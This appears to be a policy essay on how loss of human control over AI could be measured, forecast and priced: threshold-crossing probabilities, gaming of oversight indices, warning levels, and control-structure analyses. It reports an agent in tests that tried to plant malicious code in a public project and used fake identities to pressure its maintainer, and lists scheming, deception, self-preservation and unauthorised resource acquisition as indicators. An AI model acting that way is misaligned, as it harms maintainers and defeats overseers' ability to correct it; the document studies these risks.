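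Reversibility in its strictest form concerns an event, the permanent loss of a function, whereas time to human takeover is a level. A function can be permanently lost only once, but the rate of such losses can still be estimated across many organizations, just as actuaries estimate death rates by observing millions of people. If five of 200 benefits agencies permanently lost the ability to work without AI in one year, the rate would be 2.5% a year.

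That rate wouldn't carry over to a whole country. An agency that has lost its skilled caseworkers can hire some from the other 199, but if every agency has lost them, there is nobody to hire, so the loss is much harder to reverse. There is also only one humanity to observe, so ten years without a permanent loss of human control would be weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of such a loss were 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of going ten years without one.

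People might not recognise a permanent loss when it happened, either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Someone would have to show why people could not restore their influence later. Recording a loss as permanent would therefore be partly a prediction.

Many risk models could miss this kind of loss altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome, in which they include permanent disempowerment, into two parts:

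P(outcome) = P(outcome with a catastrophe) + P(outcome without one)

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the second part. A model that starts with a catastrophe and traces its consequences omits that part, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

### The chance of crossing a threshold within ten years

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time series forecasting might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects occur. Such a forecast would give the probability that an index will cross a threshold by a certain date, which is the nearest substitute for a frequency.

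Suppose a country's unsupervised share is 0.40 and a panel has chosen 0.70 as the threshold. The share follows a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that it crosses the threshold at some time within T years is

P = Φ((μT − a) / (σ√T)) + e^(2μa/σ²) × Φ((−a − μT) / (σ√T))

Here, a is the distance to the threshold (0.30), μ is the yearly drift, σ is the yearly volatility (0.05), and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the chance that the share is above the threshold at the end. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier and then fell back below it.

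| Assumed drift per year | Time to cover the gap at that drift | Above the threshold after ten years | Crosses at any time within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 3% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 30 years | 10% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 15 years | 26% | 36% |
| 0.04 | 7.5 years | 74% | 81% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed drift. Two analysts who agree on the current share, the threshold and the volatility could still arrive at 17% and 81% if they assume different drifts.

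More data would improve the estimate of the drift only slowly. Suppose the country has measured the share for ten years and found an average rise of 0.02 a year. With a volatility of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the drift runs from a fall of 0.011 a year to a rise of 0.051. Across that interval, the chance of a crossing ranges from about 1% to 94%. Measuring every week wouldn't narrow the interval, because the average yearly change depends only on the first reading, the last reading and the time between them. It would take about 96 years of data to estimate the drift to within 0.01 a year.

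The chance of a crossing also depends on the threshold. With a drift of 0.02, moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 raises the chance from 36% to 64%, and moving it to 0.80 lowers the chance to 15%.

All of this assumes that the drift stays constant, which is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that would speed up the loss of influence, while Jedlička expects people to resist. If the drift were 0.01 for five years and 0.04 for the next five, the chance of ending above the threshold would be 38%, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the first five years would have estimated 10%.

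The calculation is still worth doing, because it shows what the disagreement is about and how much depends on it. But because someone had to choose the trend, the result is a subjective probability rather than a frequency like a flood rate, even if it is written as "3.6% a year".

### When the measure becomes a target

A published index would give people a reason to improve the number, whether or not they improved what it measures. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the economist Charles Goodhart observed this problem in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later made the more general point that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

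Suppose the government tells the benefits agency to bring its unsupervised share below 75%. The share is now 94%, with caseworkers reviewing a fifth of the decisions. Caseworkers could review all one million if the agency cut the time for each from 48 minutes to just under ten. If the agency still assumed that they caught 30% of errors, it would report a share of 70% and meet the target. But if hurried caseworkers caught only 5% of errors, the true share would be 95%, slightly worse than before.

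The agency could also meet the target by giving reviewed decisions more weight, or by planting easier errors in its tests. None of this requires dishonesty, since a manager could believe that having a person look at every file is an improvement.

*Signals in the Noise* cites an extreme case from war, in which officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving the output of AI-assisted targeting systems, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. An index based on whether a human approved each decision would have recorded full human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that such oversight can create an illusion of control, and that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria.

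The problem gets worse if AI systems help decide what counts as compliance. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) argues that when a model must both follow and interpret a policy, the policy becomes a proxy target. Regulatory language and tidy formatting usually accompany real compliance, but under stress they can appear without it. If a government set targets based on an AI company's own classifications, such as Claude's judgements about human involvement in Claude's tool calls, it would need people outside the company to check those classifications.

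Targets also undermine the forecast of a threshold crossing. If agencies learn to hold the reported share at 0.65 while real oversight declines, the volatility and drift will appear to fall, which lowers the calculated chance of a crossing. Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If a government responds to a 36% chance of a crossing by hiring more reviewers, the share may never cross the threshold, and nobody will know whether the 36% was right.

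Keeping the measurement separate from the reward would reduce these problems. Outside testers could plant the errors, change them every year, and publish results for many agencies without tying any budget to them. Managers would then have less reason to distort the figures, but also less reason to act on them.

### What 22 experts left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out how much work remains before AI risk models can produce reliable numbers. It concentrates on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers only "subsets" of loss of control. The paper is meant to clarify the open questions, not to answer them.

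One of these questions is how to divide a scenario into steps. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of what attackers do at each stage, MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent. Two teams could therefore divide the same scenario into different steps and produce probabilities that aren't comparable.

There is also no way to tell how much of the total risk a set of scenarios covers, and the lack of historical analogues makes coverage especially hard to judge for loss of control. Participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a government decide which safeguard to improve first, but it can't show that the total risk is low enough to accept.

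Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because each new parameter might be correlated with the existing ones. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current models, including the bow-tie assessment of losing control by 2070, assume that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified. Bayesian networks can represent dependencies, but in their standard form they can't directly represent feedback loops. This is a serious limitation for modeling gradual disempowerment, in which people lose skills by relying on AI and then rely on it more as a result.

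The hardest problem is checking an AI risk model's estimates, because the catastrophes it describes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can show that an untested model is valid, but that waiting for the outcomes that would test it defeats the purpose of the model.

One proposal is to test parts of a model separately, for instance by using randomised trials to measure how much AI helps a novice hacker. Planted errors and drills could similarly test parts of a loss-of-control model. But a model can pass many such tests and still be badly wrong overall. If a scenario has six steps and the model underestimates the probability of each by a sixth, the true probability of the scenario is about three times the model's estimate.

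Workshop participants also increasingly agreed that the field should build several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the total risk but all rank the same safeguard first, a government has some reason to choose it. This reasoning is persuasive as long as the models don't share a mistake, such as including only the routes to disempowerment that begin with an accident.

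Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, are more pessimistic. They argue that every stage of quantitative modelling breaks down for loss of control. Modellers have no agreed steps, the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are too immature to supply the inputs. (Fillingham and one other researcher worked on both papers, so the agreement between them isn't fully independent.)

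### Warning levels

Some researchers recommend tracking the state of control without estimating a frequency. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but adds that researchers can increasingly study the risk through AI systems' capabilities, propensities and trends.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training instilled by mistake, and a gradual drift in behaviour. They then define six levels:

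| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
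| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. Britain's terrorism threat levels, which the report cites as a model, likewise guide security staff but do not give an expected number of attacks per year.

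The report took no position on the current level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. Its analysts were most concerned by the agent that, in AISI's tests, tried to get malicious code into a public software project, because it also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. They found three indicators in that case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation.

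The signs of Level 4 include three indicators in one case, and those of Level 3 include two together. Level 2 is still defensible, because the incidents weren't widespread and this one did no known harm. But the published levels don't make clear whether an incident has to show every sign of a level or only one. Two analysts with the same facts could therefore choose levels on opposite sides of the point where, according to Verma, reversibility starts to break down.

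A more basic limitation is that all seven indicators measure only how AI systems behave. Like a count of escapes, they would miss the benefits agency's loss of oversight, because its obedient AI could remain at Level 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do warn that control may be lost gradually as AI models accumulate influence in small steps. Their levels would detect a model that deceived people to gain influence, but not one that gained it because people kept giving it work.

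Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge three problems with the timing of a warning. AI may escape control in ways nobody has thought of, a system may already be in wide use by Level 4, and it may act too fast for people to contain it. Even an accurate warning at Level 4 could therefore come too late to be useful.

### Mapping who controls what

Other researchers want to examine the arrangements that keep people in control, so that they can find weaknesses before an incident. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers developed for safety-critical industries, treats an accident as a failure of control, even if no part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes its four steps:

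1. List the losses that people want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can direct what and what information comes back to them.
3. For each control action, ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short.
4. Work out why each of these failures might occur.

Carlucci and colleagues apply STPA to an imaginary but typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One of the control actions is an order to shut the agent down. Even if everybody does their job, the oversight team might give the order too late to stop the agent from finishing the damage, either because the alert spent too long in a queue or because the company's procedure for approving a shutdown was slow.

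One loss on their list is the "loss of human agency or control" over the company's infrastructure or code. STPA can include this loss without a risk model's difficulties, because it needs only a list of unacceptable outcomes. Nobody has to decide how many units of control the company has lost, or whether the loss matters apart from its consequences. For the same reason, a company can't use STPA to determine whether one loss is twice as bad as another.

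The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find problems that build up through ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues divide the company's use of the agent into six functions, such as writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and ask what happens if several are at the worse end of their normal range at the same time. Over several months, managers might make decisions that are each reasonable but all weaken control, such as granting more exceptions to the agent's restrictions, removing alerts that never catch anything, and leaving the number of reviewers unchanged as the agent writes more code.

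Suppose an error has to get past four independent controls that each miss 10% of errors. One error in 10,000 gets through. If each control instead misses 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through, although an inspector looking at any one control might see only a modest decline. This is an illustration, and FRAM itself doesn't use numbers like these.

Carlucci and colleagues also use a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in what AI companies and the law say about control. In public documents, they found someone with authority to expand an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with authority to reduce it. They note that such a person may exist inside a company without appearing in those documents.

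The results of these methods depend heavily on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using the same sources would draw different control structures and find different dangers. They worked from public descriptions, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, so it would miss an AI system that learned which checks people skip. The earlier STPA paper acknowledges that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every danger.

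Carlucci and colleagues refuse to rank the dangers they found by likelihood or severity because, they say, doing so without operational data would give a false impression of precision. This makes their results more credible, but it leaves a company with a long list of dangers and no order in which to address them.

### Decisions that need a frequency

Many decisions about control don't need a frequency. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies report the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code compared with what reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. Suppose reviewers can properly read 500 changes a week, and agents write 400 a week in January and 900 in June. The company should hire more reviewers or slow the agents down, and it can decide this without knowing how often humans will lose control.

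A measure can also help people choose how to improve it. Training 80 recruits a year instead of 60 would cut the benefits agency's time to human takeover from 3.5 years to 2.7. If another use of the same money would cut that time by only a month, the agency should train the recruits.

Stress tests don't need a frequency either. Carpenter and colleagues quote an exercise from the US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers can find out whether they would survive the attack without knowing how likely it is. Similarly, the benefits agency could ask what would happen if its AI supplier withdrew the system on a Monday morning.

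Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. Separating the groups should stop the writers from overestimating the probability of their own scenarios. The estimates would still be beliefs rather than observed frequencies. The underwriters would also need a unit for the loss, because they know how to price a contaminated office building but not a population's lost say over its future.

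The missing frequency matters most for pricing. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that pays $10 million if a country's unsupervised share crosses 0.70 within ten years. Ignoring interest, the expected payout is $1.7 million if the drift is 0.01, $3.6 million if it is 0.02 and $8.1 million if it is 0.04. An insurer that didn't know which drift was right would have to charge close to $8.1 million, and few buyers who believed the drift was 0.01 would pay that. The buyer might also have some influence over how the government measures the share.

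Rules about tolerable risk have the same problem. The aviation limit of one failure per billion flight hours works because engineers can estimate failure rates. A regulator could require an AI company to stay below Level 3, but couldn't tell whether that was stricter or more lenient than the aviation rule. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, but no one can tell from their warning levels whether the probability is above or below 5%.

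Comparing different risks is harder still. Suppose a minister can pay for either a flood wall or the agency's extra recruits. Engineers estimate that the wall would prevent an average of $3 million of damage a year, while the recruits would cut the time people need to take over from the AI by about ten months. To compare the two, the minister needs to know how often the agency will have to work without its AI. The supplier's record of outages might give a rate for technical failures, but there is no such record for people wanting to change course and finding that they can't. For that risk, the minister would also have to decide what ten months of control are worth.
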